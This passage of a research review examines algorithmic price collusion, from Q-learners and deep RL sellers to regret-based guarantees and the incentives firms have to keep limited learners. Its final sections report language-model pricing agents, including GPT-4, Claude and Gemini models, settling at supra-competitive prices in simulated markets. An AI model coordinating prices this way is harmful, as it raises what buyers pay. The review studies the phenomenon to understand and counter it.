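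The type of market also made a large difference. In one version, the two products were identical, the cheaper seller served everybody, and costs were zero. Only PPO with continuous prices reached a competitive outcome in that market, in 46% of runs. In another version, each seller could serve at most 60% of potential buyers, and no method reached a competitive outcome in any run. Deng and colleagues suggest that profits change more abruptly with price in these two markets, which makes learning harder.

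In the market with limited capacity, the choice of benchmark is a simpler explanation for prices above 0. The researchers took the competitive price to be 0. But a rival that charges 0 cannot serve everyone, so a seller that charges 0.2 can sell 0.2 units to the remaining buyers and earn 0.04. Both sellers charging 0 is therefore not an equilibrium, and prices above 0 in this market are not evidence of a failure to compete. A seller that charges 0.2 earns at least 0.04 whatever its rival does, which is already about a third of its share of the monopoly profit.

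*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) tested whether better learners would collude faster. Pairs of soft actor-critic learners set continuous prices in the standard market and remembered one round. Over 100 runs, the profit index averaged about 0.3 and ranged from 0.1 to 0.6 after 50,000 rounds, compared with roughly a million rounds for Q-learning. At one price change an hour, 50,000 rounds would still take about six years.

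Frick then froze the strategies and forced one seller to make the most profitable one-round cut. The cut failed to pay in 36% of tests. In these cases, the rival cut its price for one round and both prices then climbed back gradually. Of these cuts, 83% also failed to pay when the seller repeated them for five rounds.

These runs are reasonable evidence that some deep learners acquire working punishments, but not that most do. A profit index of 0.3 is lower than the 0.4 that sellers would score by choosing prices uniformly at random. The share of unprofitable cuts was also 41% after only 10,000 rounds, when prices were close to competitive and a cut would have gained little even without punishment. Frick stresses that the profitable cuts typically gained only hundredths of a percent, averaged over 100 rounds, but a gain that small is not evidence of punishment. At a price of 1.56, which gives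 an index of 0.3, a cut that met no retaliation would gain just 0.9% in one round, or about 0.01% over 100.

Studies disagree most sharply about PPO. Frick reports that PPO sellers passed a profit index of 0.8 within about 5,000 rounds, whereas Deng and colleagues found an index near 0 after 100,000. Frick's PPO sellers charged high prices whatever the rival did, so either could have gained by undercutting. Perhaps with more training they would have discovered this and the high prices would have disappeared. The two studies also used different settings, so only a longer run of Frick's version could test this explanation.

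What the learner can observe and do may matter as much as the learning method. Banerjee (2026), in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, trained DQN sellers in a market with the same demand and costs, and they reached an average price of 1.646. Their index was 0.38 by price and about 0.57 by profit, far above the values for the DQN sellers of 2025. Banerjee condensed the last eight rounds into four facts: the seller's own price level, the rival's, the direction of the rival's recent moves and how long they had lasted. The sellers chose among six moves relative to the rival's price, such as a large cut, a match or a small step above it.

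With these moves, a seller can follow a rival's price up or down in a single action. The trained sellers lowered their prices after a rival's cut and raised them after a rival's increase, and a forced cut of three grid steps was unprofitable. This behavior looks more like that of a human cartel than the tabular Q-learners' behavior did, although a longer series of cuts might still have been profitable. Banerjee changed both the information and the moves, so we can't tell which change raised prices.

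Explanations based on the method alone are less convincing. Deng and colleagues argue that Q-learning locks in high prices because it learns immediately from consecutive, similar rounds, while DQN trains on a random sample of stored rounds. But soft actor-critic also trains on stored rounds, and its prices were higher than DQN's. None of these studies tested whether DQN's prices would rise if it trained without stored rounds.

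### Low regret is not enough

Simulations can always miss a bad case, so some researchers look for guarantees. Many of these concern regret, which is how much more a learner would have earned by following the best alternative in hindsight. External regret compares the learner's payoff with what it would have earned by taking one fixed action in every round. Internal regret measures what the learner would have gained by replacing one action with another each time it took the first. A learner has low regret if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

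In the two-price game, each round at H adds 0.3 to a seller's external regret, because L would have earned 0.3 more. Two sellers with low external regret must therefore charge L almost always. But Nisan and Zerah prove that in a logit market with many prices, sellers with low external regret can reach arbitrarily high prices.

The construction uses a market in which sellers have no costs, every buyer buys from one of them, and the competitive price is 2. Suppose both sellers charge 10 in about 99% of rounds and both charge 1,000 in the rest. They split the buyers, so each earns 5 when the price is 10 and 500 when it is 1,000, for an average of 9.9 per round.

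A seller that always charged 8.05 would earn more in ordinary rounds but miss the rare windfalls, and would average 7.1. One that always charged 993 would average 9.8. No fixed price would average more than the 9.9 each seller already earns, so neither has external regret. But if a seller replaced only its price of 10 with 8.05, its profit in ordinary rounds would rise from 5 to 7.05, so both have high internal regret.

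Nothing suggests that common learners would find such a pattern. Nisan and Zerah rely on a general result that, for any pattern of this kind, some low-regret learner converges to it, but that learner may have to be designed for the purpose. They also ran two standard low-regret methods, multiplicative weights and follow the perturbed leader, in the market with 15 prices, and both reached the competitive price. Multiplicative weights shifts probability towards actions that have done well. Follow the perturbed leader adds random noise to each action's past total and picks the action with the highest sum.

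A different property, domination avoidance, protects buyers. Nisan and Zerah call an action empirically dominated if some other action would have earned more in all but at most a small share δ of the rounds so far. A domination-avoiding learner almost never takes such an action in the long run.

Two sellers of this kind push each other's prices towards the competitive level. In the standard market, a price of 1.68 earns more than 1.97 whatever the rival charges, so both sellers abandon 1.97. Once they have abandoned the highest prices, somewhat lower ones earn less than a cheaper alternative in nearly every round, so the sellers abandon those too. The same process removes prices that are too low. Nisan and Zerah prove that it ends within two grid steps of the competitive price, or within about 0.08 of 1.47 on the 15-price grid.

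Many familiar learners have this property, including all those with low internal regret. Exp3, a low-regret method that uses only its own payoffs, also has it, and Abada and colleagues found that Exp3 did not collude in their simulations. The guarantee still holds for a seller with memory if it runs a separate domination-avoiding learner for each situation it remembers. But both sellers must have the property, and the proof covers the long run without establishing how soon prices fall. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues showed that prices can still stay near the monopoly level if only one seller has low regret.

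### Foresight

A domination-avoiding learner judges a price by its immediate profit. Nisan and Zerah argue that Q-learners can collude because they also count future profit. A Q-learner can learn that a price cut leads both sellers to charge low prices, and so avoid a cut that would raise its profit today. In their comparison, a domination-avoiding learner fails the "Marshmallow test", a psychology experiment in which children could earn a larger reward by waiting. They expect "sufficiently clever" agents to pass it and to be able to collude.

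The audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso casts doubt on this account of Q-learning. The sellers had learned to look far enough ahead to avoid a single price cut, but not far enough to find the longer plans that would have been profitable.

High prices also don't require foresight. Asker and colleagues' sellers had no memory or patience, yet they kept their prices high because they did not learn what other prices would earn. Q-learners can therefore fall outside Nisan and Zerah's guarantee because they are patient or because they don't learn what other prices would earn, and both reasons probably applied in the 2020 experiment.

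Foresight matters more once learners are well informed. Asker and colleagues' patient sellers could still charge high prices when they learned about every price, and many of den Boer and colleagues' sellers reached equilibria in which undercutting was not profitable. *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion* supports this in theory by giving conditions under which actor-critic learners have a positive probability of learning to alternate between collusion and punishment. Nisan and Zerah are thus right about what foresight makes possible, even if foresight does not explain most of the high prices in the Q-learning simulations.

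### When one behaviour is harder to learn

Researchers saw early on that a stronger learner can become either more or less cooperative. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained pairs of deep Q-networks in two simple video games. In Gathering, players earn a point for each apple they collect and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other player. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and both earn more if they are close together when one catches it. Defection means firing often in Gathering and hunting alone in Wolfpack.

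Larger networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain this by the difficulty of each behaviour, since the harder one became more common in both games. Defecting is harder in Gathering because hitting a moving rival takes aim, while collecting apples peacefully takes little attention to the other player. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is simple, and cooperating is harder because the wolves have to coordinate.

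The payoffs alone would not have predicted this, because both games could produce the payoff table of a prisoner's dilemma. The researchers measured the payoffs by matching trained cooperators and defectors against each other and recording the average rewards.

Other kinds of strength had different effects. Players that gave more weight to the future defected more in both games. In Gathering, this is probably because a player benefits from removing a rival only later, when it can collect more apples alone. Players that trained on a larger store of past experience defected less in both games. The extra experience helped them dodge the beam in Gathering and hunt together in Wolfpack.

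Patience therefore hindered cooperation here, although sellers need it to sustain a threat. For pricing, this suggests asking which behaviour is harder to learn. Undercutting a rival takes one good estimate, while punishing a cut, stopping in time and returning to high prices takes several. An improving seller may therefore learn to undercut before it learns to punish.

### Whether harm falls and then rises again

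That order of learning suggests the conjecture that weak learners may do a lot of harm because they fail to notice profitable price cuts. Competent learners may do less because they find the cuts, and strategically skilled learners may do more than competent ones because they can make the cuts unprofitable.

The best-supported effect of stronger learning is a fall in prices. Prices dropped when Asker and colleagues gave sellers the information they had been missing, when Calvano and colleagues' sellers without memory explored at random, and when Deng and colleagues replaced tabular learning with DQN or PPO. But in Cho and Williams's market, sellers with the more general model charged more. Weak sellers can also charge too little, so weakness does not always hurt buyers.

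There is less evidence for the rise, and it comes from special cases. Den Boer and colleagues' sellers had only two prices to learn about. Frick's and Banerjee's deep learners may be further examples, but they were not checked against every possible plan. Among language models, *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that two patient agents reached sustained collusion after 195 rounds on average, but that none emerged when one of them faced a Q-learner.

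Calvano and colleagues' 2023 note comes closest to showing the whole curve in one market. Better exploration lowered prices, and adding a memory of one round then raised them again. But exploration and memory are different abilities, so this sequence does not follow a single scale of competence, and a seller with memory but poor exploration would not fit anywhere in it.

None of these studies trains learners of steadily increasing ability in the same market and calculates the best reply at every stage, so nobody knows where the low point lies, how wide it is, or whether it exists in markets with many sellers and changing demand. Theory does not guarantee the rise either. Patient sellers that reply perfectly to each other can be in equilibrium at the competitive price or at a high one, so skill makes collusion possible but not certain.

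## Whether designers would keep a limited learner

Researchers chose how capable the learners in these simulations were, but in a market, firms make that choice. The Q-learners in Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's audit missed profitable price cuts, and a firm has reason to replace a program that does that. If one firm upgrades and takes its rival's customers, the rival should upgrade too, and prices should fall. On this view, coordination that comes from a learner's limits would end once a firm noticed those limits.

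The argument depends on a better program earning more even after the rival responds to it, which is true in some models but not others.

### Ignoring rivals or modelling them

Wu and Zeevi support the objection most directly. Their sellers follow the estimate-then-optimize rule in a market with noisy demand, and add a small random change to each price. Oblivious sellers leave their rivals' prices out of the model, while informed sellers include them and predict that each rival will charge its average past price.

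If all the sellers are oblivious and their experiments fade, their average prices can settle anywhere in a range, depending on chance, because the link r between the sellers' prices can end up at many different values. In simulations, pairs of sellers whose experiments faded at the same rate mostly ended above the competitive price. When one seller's experiments faded much more slowly than the other's, prices clustered near the competitive level.

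The seller that experiments more also learns more. Its own price varies so much that its rival's movements hardly affect its estimates, so it ends up setting the best price against the rival's average price. The other seller usually keeps a wrong estimate and continues to earn less than it would with its best reply. Wu and Zeevi therefore expect each seller to experiment more to avoid falling behind, until all of them experiment at a constant rate.

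Prices then converge to the competitive level, but the experiments continue to reduce profits. In the market from the earlier section on omitted rivals, where the competitive price is 1.56, random price changes with a standard deviation of 0.2 reduce a seller's profit from 2.44 to 2.40 a round. The proof requires experiments that are large relative to the influence of rivals' prices. Prices still converged in all 18 simulated settings that broke this condition, most of which broke it by a wide margin.

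Informed sellers can experiment less over time because their model is correct, so they do not need constant variation to offset a bias. The table reproduces Wu and Zeevi's comparison of the two types of seller, with profits calculated for the same market.

| | Seller B is oblivious | Seller B is informed |
|---|---|---|
| Seller A is oblivious | Both earn less than the competitive profit (2.40 each) | A earns less (2.40), B earns the competitive profit (2.44) |
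| Seller A is informed | A earns the competitive profit (2.44), B earns less (2.40) | Both earn the competitive profit (2.44 each) |

When both sellers are oblivious, both pay for constant experiments and neither gets a high price in return. When only one is informed, it learns the true demand curve despite its rival's experiments and soon stops paying for its own, while the oblivious seller keeps paying. When both are informed, they reach the competitive price and neither has a lasting cost. Being informed is therefore the better choice whatever the other seller does, and the only Nash equilibrium is for both to be informed.

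The weak point is the cell with two oblivious sellers, which assumes that both already experiment at a constant rate. If their experiments had instead faded together and both had settled at the monopoly price of 2.08, each would earn 2.60, more than in any cell of the table. Wu and Zeevi use regret to measure a seller's reason to experiment more. Here the regret is 0.17 a round, which is what a seller would gain by cutting its price to 1.67 while the rival stayed at 2.08. But the rival refits its demand curve too, and if both prices then fell to the competitive level, the seller would have no regret but would earn only 2.44. A firm that foresaw this might prefer not to experiment more.

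Collecting rivals' prices may also cost money, as Wu and Zeevi acknowledge. If the data cost more than 0.04 a round in this market, both sellers would stay oblivious to each other's prices, but their constant experiments would still keep the price competitive. A limit can therefore persist without harming buyers.

### A bias that designers would choose

Compte (2023), in *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, found that a firm might make its learner more cooperative, whereas the objection also assumes that the firm would fix its learner by making it compete harder. Two Q-learners without memory play a prisoner's dilemma in which each earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector earns 2.5 and a lone cooperator loses 0.5. Before the game, each designer can add a fixed bonus to their learner's estimate for cooperation. The bonus affects the learner's choices but not its payoffs.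 The table shows learner A's average earnings over 90 runs of 10,000 rounds, with starting estimates that favoured defection.

| A's bonus | B's bonus is 0 | B's bonus is 0.04 | B's bonus is 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.16 | 1.56 | 1.89 |
| 0.04 | 1.45 | 1.74 | 1.87 |
| 0.08 | 0.50 | 1.49 | 1.87 |

Without bonuses, the learners cooperated with each other in 16% of rounds. When A alone had a bonus of 0.04, this rose to 50%. A's payoff increased from 1.16 to 1.45, so its designer would add the bonus even though B gained more. When both had a bonus of 0.04, neither designer could gain by changing their own learner's bonus. Bonuses of 0.06 were also an equilibrium, but by a margin of only 0.01, which could be due to chance. A bonus of 0.08 was too large against a rival without a bonus, which learned to defect while A kept cooperating.

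The bonus works because unbiased learners get stuck in long spells of joint defection. A learner that cooperates while the other defects gets a lower payoff, so it lowers its estimate of cooperation even further. The learners escape only if both happen to cooperate at the same time often enough to raise both estimates. With a bonus, they fall into these spells less often and leave them sooner.

Compte found the same incentive in a market with seven prices and the standard form of demand, but with products that were closer substitutes. Unbiased learners had a profit-based collusion index of about 0.18. In equilibrium, each designer gave every price a bonus equal to 3% of the profit from that price if the rival matched it, and the index rose to 0.67. These figures come from only eight runs for each pair of bonuses.

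Independent noise in payoffs did not remove the designers' incentive to add a bonus, although such noise stopped Hansen, Misra and Pai's identical sellers from moving in step. Lowering the learning rate from 0.5 to 0.1 did remove the gain from being the first to add one, though large bonuses on both sides remained an equilibrium. When a lone cooperator earned 0.5 instead of losing 0.5, leaving out the bonus was the only equilibrium in long runs. But the unbiased learners in that version already averaged 1.83 out of a possible 2, so the designers had little room to improve them.

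These results show that designers can profit from a bias, but Compte's designers could change only the bonus. According to Frick, den Boer and colleagues object that designers with a freer choice might not keep Q-learning, because a rational firm would exploit a rival's Q-learner during training and use a different program.

Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, give firms more choice. Each firm selects a type of pretrained pricing strategy and decides how it should adapt to an unfamiliar rival in a limited number of rounds. When the firms had equal costs, every kind of algorithm tested had at least one equilibrium with a collusive outcome. When costs differed, the firms' rational choices removed most of the collusion, and a shorter period of play also reduced it among Q-learners. Strategies trained with the upper-confidence-bound rule colluded with their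 training partners, but a rival that replied optimally could often exploit them. So firms that can choose still keep some of the limits that lead to collusion, but similarity between the firms and a long relationship seem to make this more likely.

### When a wrong model earns more

A wrong belief can be profitable if it changes what the rival does. In *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability*, He and Libgober (2020) compare the payoffs of players with right and wrong models and assume that the more successful model spreads.

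In their main example, two firms decide how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose the profit per unit is 1 minus total output. Two firms with the right model each produce 1/3 and earn 0.111. A firm that believes its output lowers the price only half as much as it really does will produce 1/2. Its rival's best reply is to produce 1/4, so the mistaken firm earns 0.125. The error commits the firm to high output, and a firm that always chose the best reply to its rival could not make that commitment.

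Buyers benefit from this mistake because total output rises. When firms set prices, the useful mistake is to charge too much, because a rival responds by raising its own price. In the market from Wu and Zeevi's comparison, if one seller believes that a unit increase in its price reduces its sales by 0.92 units, when the true figure is 1, it charges 1.63 and an informed rival responds with 1.58. The mistaken seller earns 2.446, compared with 2.441 if it had used the right model. Even this small gain means that being informed is no longer the best choice once sellers can pick from more than two models.

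An oblivious seller could even arrive at this belief by itself. If it held each test price long enough for an informed rival to respond, the rival would raise its own price by 0.2 for every unit increase in the seller's price, and the seller would lose only 1 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.92 units of sales. Wu and Zeevi's informed sellers respond to a long-run average, so they do not react to individual experiments this way.

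He and Libgober also show why players who use a wrong model to learn from data can do better than players with a fixed wrong belief. Their most successful mistaken players have an "illusion of control", the belief that outcomes depend only on their own actions. Such players can learn a different commitment for each kind of market they face. He and Libgober prove that in some environments, a wrong model can displace the right one only if players use it to learn from data in this way.

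### Committing to a low-regret learner

In the model by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, prices stay high even though neither seller has a wrong belief or makes a threat. Two sellers with no costs face a buyer who pays at most 1 and buys from the seller with the lower price. If both sellers competed, the price would be close to zero. Seller A installs a low-regret learner, and seller B then looks for a profitable way to price against it.

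Even a crude policy raises prices. Suppose B draws a random price between 0 and 1 in every round and ignores what A does. If A charges p, it makes the sale with probability 1 − p, so it earns the most at p = 0.5. A's learner settles there and earns an average of 0.25 a round. B makes the sale when it draws a price below 0.5, so it earns an average of 0.125 a round, and the buyer pays an average of 0.375.

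B can do better by choosing how often to draw each price so that A's expected profit is about 0.37 at any price from 0.37 to almost 1, but slightly higher at the top of that range. A settles just below 1, B undercuts it in about 63% of rounds, and each earns about 0.37. The buyer now pays about 0.74 on average. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues calculated this outcome for grids of up to 200 prices. Their general proof guarantees only a smaller share of the monopoly profit, but it covers any low-regret learner and any policy for B that earns at least as much as drawing prices uniformly at random.

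If A's learner also has low internal regret, neither seller can gain in the long run by switching to any other algorithm. A can't gain because its learner is already a best reply to B's random prices. If B installed a learner with low internal regret too, both sellers would end up near the competitive price and earn almost nothing. This is the clearest counterexample to the objection, although it requires B to understand how A's learner works and both sellers to keep their algorithms for a long time.

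### Whether the rival reacts

These results differ partly because they rest on different assumptions about what the rival notices. Players in He and Libgober's paper can tell which model their opponent uses. If they could not, and faced only one kind of market, players with a wrong model could not earn more than players with the right one, because everybody would face the same mix of opponents and players with the right model would reply best to it.

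In a market with two sellers, a seller's commitment to a higher price can influence its rival even if the rival cannot see the code. An informed rival that tracks the seller's average price responds to whatever the seller's algorithm does. The objection is strongest in large markets, where one seller's choice has little effect on the others and an upgrade mainly improves the seller's own responses.

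### How fast firms replace their algorithms

An upgrade that raises profit at first can lower it later. If one of the two oblivious sellers at the monopoly price of 2.08 switches to 1.67, it gains 0.17 a round until its rival responds. If both prices then drop to the competitive level, it earns 0.16 a round less than if it had stayed at 2.08. If the rival takes 100 rounds to respond, the seller is ahead in total for about the first 207 rounds and behind after that. A firm that reviews its software after 50 rounds would keep the upgrade, but a firm that could predict its profit over 1,000 rounds would not have switched.

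Whether a firm would keep a limited learner also depends on how it measures success. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) distinguishes between judging an algorithm by everything it earns while learning and judging it by what it earns in the long run. Exploration costs nothing under the long-run measure, but it is expensive for a firm that counts every round, which gives that firm a reason to keep a learner that explores too little.

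Firms may also choose how quickly their algorithms learn. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026) shows that if undercutting gains a firm more against a high-price rival than a low-price one, faster learning is always better and the firms' choices never settle. If undercutting gains more against a low-price rival, both firms may choose a moderate speed, because learning faster also changes how the rival's algorithm learns. An upgrade race also need not start among Dou and colleagues' speculators, who could coordinate on learning rates that made them learn badly.

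### Whether sellers share a vendor

In all of these models, each firm chooses for itself. If competing sellers buy their software from one vendor, the vendor chooses for all of them and can keep a limit that raises their joint profit, even if each seller would gain by dropping it alone.

A shared vendor can also create the symmetry between sellers that high prices sometimes depend on. Wu and Zeevi consider it unlikely that oblivious sellers would reduce their experiments at the same rate without coordinating, but two copies of a program with the same default settings would do so. They also cite Cao and Hu (2026), in which a shared AI model produces supra-competitive prices by making the sellers' prices move together.

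Shared software can also help a wrong model become established. He and Libgober describe a model that does badly when it is rare and well when it is common. In a version of their investment game, two players earn 2 each if both invest little and 2.5 each if both invest a lot. If only one invests a lot, that player earns 0.5 and the other earns 3. Players with the wrong model overestimate how much their investments reinforce each other. When such players are rare, they invest a lot against players with the right model and earn 0.5. When they are common, they earn 2.5 with each other, but they learn from experience to invest little against the few players with the right model, who earn only 2. A firm that adopted such a model alone would probably drop it, but a vendor could introduce it to many customers at once.

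Whether a limit lasts could then depend on how a vendor tests its updates. Suppose two of its customers are the oblivious sellers at 2.08, and the vendor has an update that finds the best reply. If it tries the update on one of them for a few rounds, that seller's profit rises from 2.60 to 2.78, and the update looks like an improvement. If it gives the update to both and waits for prices to settle, their profits fall to 2.44, and the vendor has a reason to withdraw it.

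## Pricing by language models

A firm that buys pricing software may now get a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that reads a description of the market and writes back a price. It can start pricing at once, without the hundreds of thousands of rounds of experimentation that Q-learners go through. A Q-learner updates its value estimates after every round, while most language-model agents keep the same internal weights throughout. Their prices change only because the text they receive changes. That text contains the firm's instructions (the prompt), a record of recent rounds and short notes that the model wrote earlier.

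### Learning from a written record

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices in the standard two-seller market for 300 rounds. Each agent had instructions to maximize long-run profit and saw its notes, along with the prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds. Prices settled above the competitive level, and joint profit was close to the monopoly level when the prompt ended by repeating the profit goal.

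Prices were lower, though still too high, when the prompt added that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Asker and colleagues' simple learners lacked this kind of information, but GPT-4 already had it. When Fish and colleagues asked agents with the first prompt whether a lower price sells more, the agents consistently answered yes. The added wording therefore changed prices without giving the agents new information about demand.

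When the researchers rewound runs to an early round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set substantially higher prices. This is good evidence that such notes raise prices. But the words "price war" or "pricing war" appeared in only 239 of the roughly 88,000 sentences the agents wrote, so such notes are probably one cause among several.

### Four cheap models

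Lee used the same demand formula with four sellers, which gives a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. The four models were the cheapest from their providers. Lee turned off or minimized their reasoning, the text a model writes to work through a problem before it answers. Each agent received the last 20 rounds and two notes of up to 40 words. Lee tested 11 market compositions, from four copies of one model to one copy of each, and ran each composition 20 times for 200 rounds. The table shows results from the last 50 rounds in the markets where all four sellers used the same model.

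| Model | Collusion index, by profit | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| GPT-5 nano | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |

The results for Gemini and Claude depended largely on their opening prices. Gemini sellers opened at 3.00 and Claude sellers at 2.50 in all 220 cases for each model. Their prices then fell for up to 30 rounds and almost stopped changing. From round 31, Claude sellers changed their price in 3% of rounds and Gemini sellers in 8%. DeepSeek sellers kept adjusting their prices, and half of their runs ended near the competitive price after a series of one-cent cuts.

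### Whether a price above the monopoly level is coordination

GPT-5 nano's prices drifted up to between 2.8 and 3.2 in 14 of its 20 runs and fell below cost in two. Its notes contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay near the rivals' prices and adjust if the gap grew too large. When all four sellers follow each other, a price change by one moves the others in the same direction, and nothing brings prices back to their earlier level.

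The sellers moved together but earned less than they would have by competing, so this isn't harmful coordination in the sense of a pattern that benefits sellers. It still harmed buyers, who were on average slightly worse off than under a monopoly.

Four of the 20 Gemini runs failed in a different way. All four sellers opened at 3.00 and stayed there, and they described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium. By the market's formulas, each earned 0.034 a round, but would have earned 0.082 at the competitive price. If one seller had cut its price to 1.79 while the others stayed at 3.00, it would have earned 0.54, about 16 times as much. The usual threat of a return to competition couldn't have deterred such a cut, because every seller would have earned more under permanent competition. These runs are the clearest case of limited learning among language models, because the sellers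 stopped experimenting at a price that was bad for them.

### Larger models and more reasoning

Lee and Park (2026), a separate team, tested nine models with two and three sellers in *Faithful yet Collusive*. The table gives the collusion index, measured by profit. B stands for billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

| Model | Two sellers | Three sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
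| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | −0.55 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.82 | −0.68 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.89 | not tested |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.13 | −0.59 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −1.57 |

The three proprietary models scored above the competitive level, and all the open models except Mistral scored below it. Lee and Park interpret the negative scores as destructive competition. Prices far above the monopoly level would also give a negative score, but Llama's scores are so low that its sellers must have lost money by charging less than cost.

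If that reading is right, most of the weak models made a mistake that helped buyers, unlike the weak learners in the conjecture that harm first falls and then rises with skill. Comparing models from different companies cannot isolate the effect of skill, because the companies also trained them differently. Comparisons within a family are more useful, but their results conflict. Sonnet, the larger of the two Claude models, scored higher than Haiku in both markets. Among the three Qwen models, the middle-sized one scored highest in both markets, and the largest scored lowest in the market with two sellers.

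The set-up matters at least as much as the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.19 with three sellers in Lee and Park's experiment and 0.79 with four in Lee's, although more sellers should make coordination harder. Lee and Park's agents saw only the latest prices and their total profit so far, and had to reason step by step. Lee's agents saw 20 rounds of history and their own notes, and answered without reasoning.

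*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* paired a 32B model with a 14B one and found that the gap in ability did not break their coordination. The larger model led and the smaller one followed. Prices ended 21% above the competitive level, almost the same as the 22% for two equal models, but took much longer to settle.

More reasoning has not brought prices down to the competitive level either. Fish and colleagues report that their results still hold with GPT-5.2, a much later model than GPT-4, at a high reasoning setting. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) varied the reasoning of a single model, GPT-5.6 Terra, in a market where two sellers offer identical products and the cheaper seller serves everybody. Competitive prices in this market are at most about 0.13, and the monopoly price of 0.36 is also the highest allowed. One agent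 saw the full history and the other saw a summary.

Without reasoning, both agents charged 0.36 in almost every round and split the profit equally. With a medium amount of reasoning, the market price averaged 0.34 at the end, and the agent with the full history took 96% of the profit. That agent had apparently found that it gained by charging slightly less, and its rival did not respond well enough to recover its share. So reasoning may have removed one seller's limit while leaving buyers almost as badly off. Each setting was run only once, so chance could account for some of the difference.

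None of these pricing studies used the most capable models of late 2026, and none tested models of different ability from the same family while checking, for each model, whether a seller could gain by deviating.

### What the agents can see

In the earlier models, sellers that ignored their rivals' prices often ended up charging too much, but hiding the rival's price from language models lowered their prices. Bichler and colleagues first gave agents in the standard two-seller market the full record, including the rival's prices, and the agents charged about the monopoly price. The researchers then changed the set-up one part at a time and ran each version five times.

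- Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the collusion index, measured by price.
- Replacing the round-by-round record with a summary also roughly halved it.
- Shortening the record did not lower prices.
- Having the agent give probabilities for different prices, instead of a single price, did not lower them either.

The index fell to 0.13 when the researchers hid the rival's price, summarized the record, asked the agent for probabilities and let it revise them only every 50 rounds. Individual runs varied widely, so the size of each effect is uncertain.

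These results count against two explanations from earlier sections, that agents overcharge because they lack information about the rival and that a short memory keeps their prices high. To keep prices high, these agents needed to see what the rival charged. A seller needs this information to punish a price cut, but also to copy a price without meaning to punish, so the experiment doesn't show which the agents were doing.

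Hiding rivals' prices from agents also does not reliably prevent coordination. In a market with identical products, Bichler and colleagues had an agent that could see its rival's prices compete with one that could not. The second agent inferred from its own sales that high prices were still profitable, so it raised its price along with the first agent's but kept it slightly lower. The market price averaged 0.26, about twice the competitive level, and the second agent took 71% of the profit at the end of the single run.

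### Patience, rivals and the number of sellers

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* tested whether patience matters for language models too. Its agents, built on the open reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, had instructions to maximize profit over longer or shorter periods.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
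| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learner with learning switched off | 2% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Before these tests, the agents had come within 5% of both the competitive price in a one-round game and the best price for a monopolist. They could evidently find a good price when they had no future rounds to consider, so their high prices in longer games are unlikely to come from not knowing which price is most profitable in the current round.

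The first three rows fit strategic coordination but don't prove it. An instruction to care only about immediate profit can make a language model undercut whether or not it had been avoiding retaliation before. The researchers say that their experiments do not identify how the agents coordinate.

The effect of more sellers is also unsettled. Prices collapsed here with five agents, but Lee's four Claude sellers earned close to the monopoly profit. In single runs by Bichler and colleagues, three language models with the same set-up repeatedly raised and undercut a high price, while four eventually stayed at the maximum.

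Mixing models from different providers did not reliably help buyers. Across all the market compositions Lee tested, the collusion index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in markets with one model, a difference that chance could easily explain. A market with two Gemini and two Claude sellers scored 0.92, more than markets with only Gemini or only Claude sellers, while the market with one seller of each kind scored 0.02. Gemini's high opening price seems to explain much of this gap, since the other models settled at higher prices when enough Gemini sellers were present.

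The sellers that pulled prices up gained less than their rivals. When two Gemini sellers faced two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. Because of that six-cent difference, DeepSeek had an index of 0.87 and Gemini 0.59. After the first 30 rounds, when a rival undercut a Gemini seller, that seller lowered its price in the next round only 22% of the time, so Gemini's disadvantage continued.

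### Keeping the same partner

Training agents is a cleaner way to study what they learn from their rivals. In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) trained agents in the standard market and randomly assigned each either a permanent partner or a partner redrawn from a group of four about every 50 rounds. Each agent combined a small language model with a Q-learning table, and the table set the price.

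Permanent partners raised the profit-based collusion index by an average of 0.27 over training. The increase was just as large when the agents could not see their rivals' prices: the index averaged 0.53 with permanent partners and 0.23 with changing ones. These agents could not retaliate because the table contained no information about the rival. A plain Q-learner without a language model showed the same effect. This is strong evidence that Q-learning can produce coordination without punishment, perhaps through the spontaneous coupling that Banchio and Mantegazza described. However, when the researchers trained the language model alone, it priced close to the competitive level.

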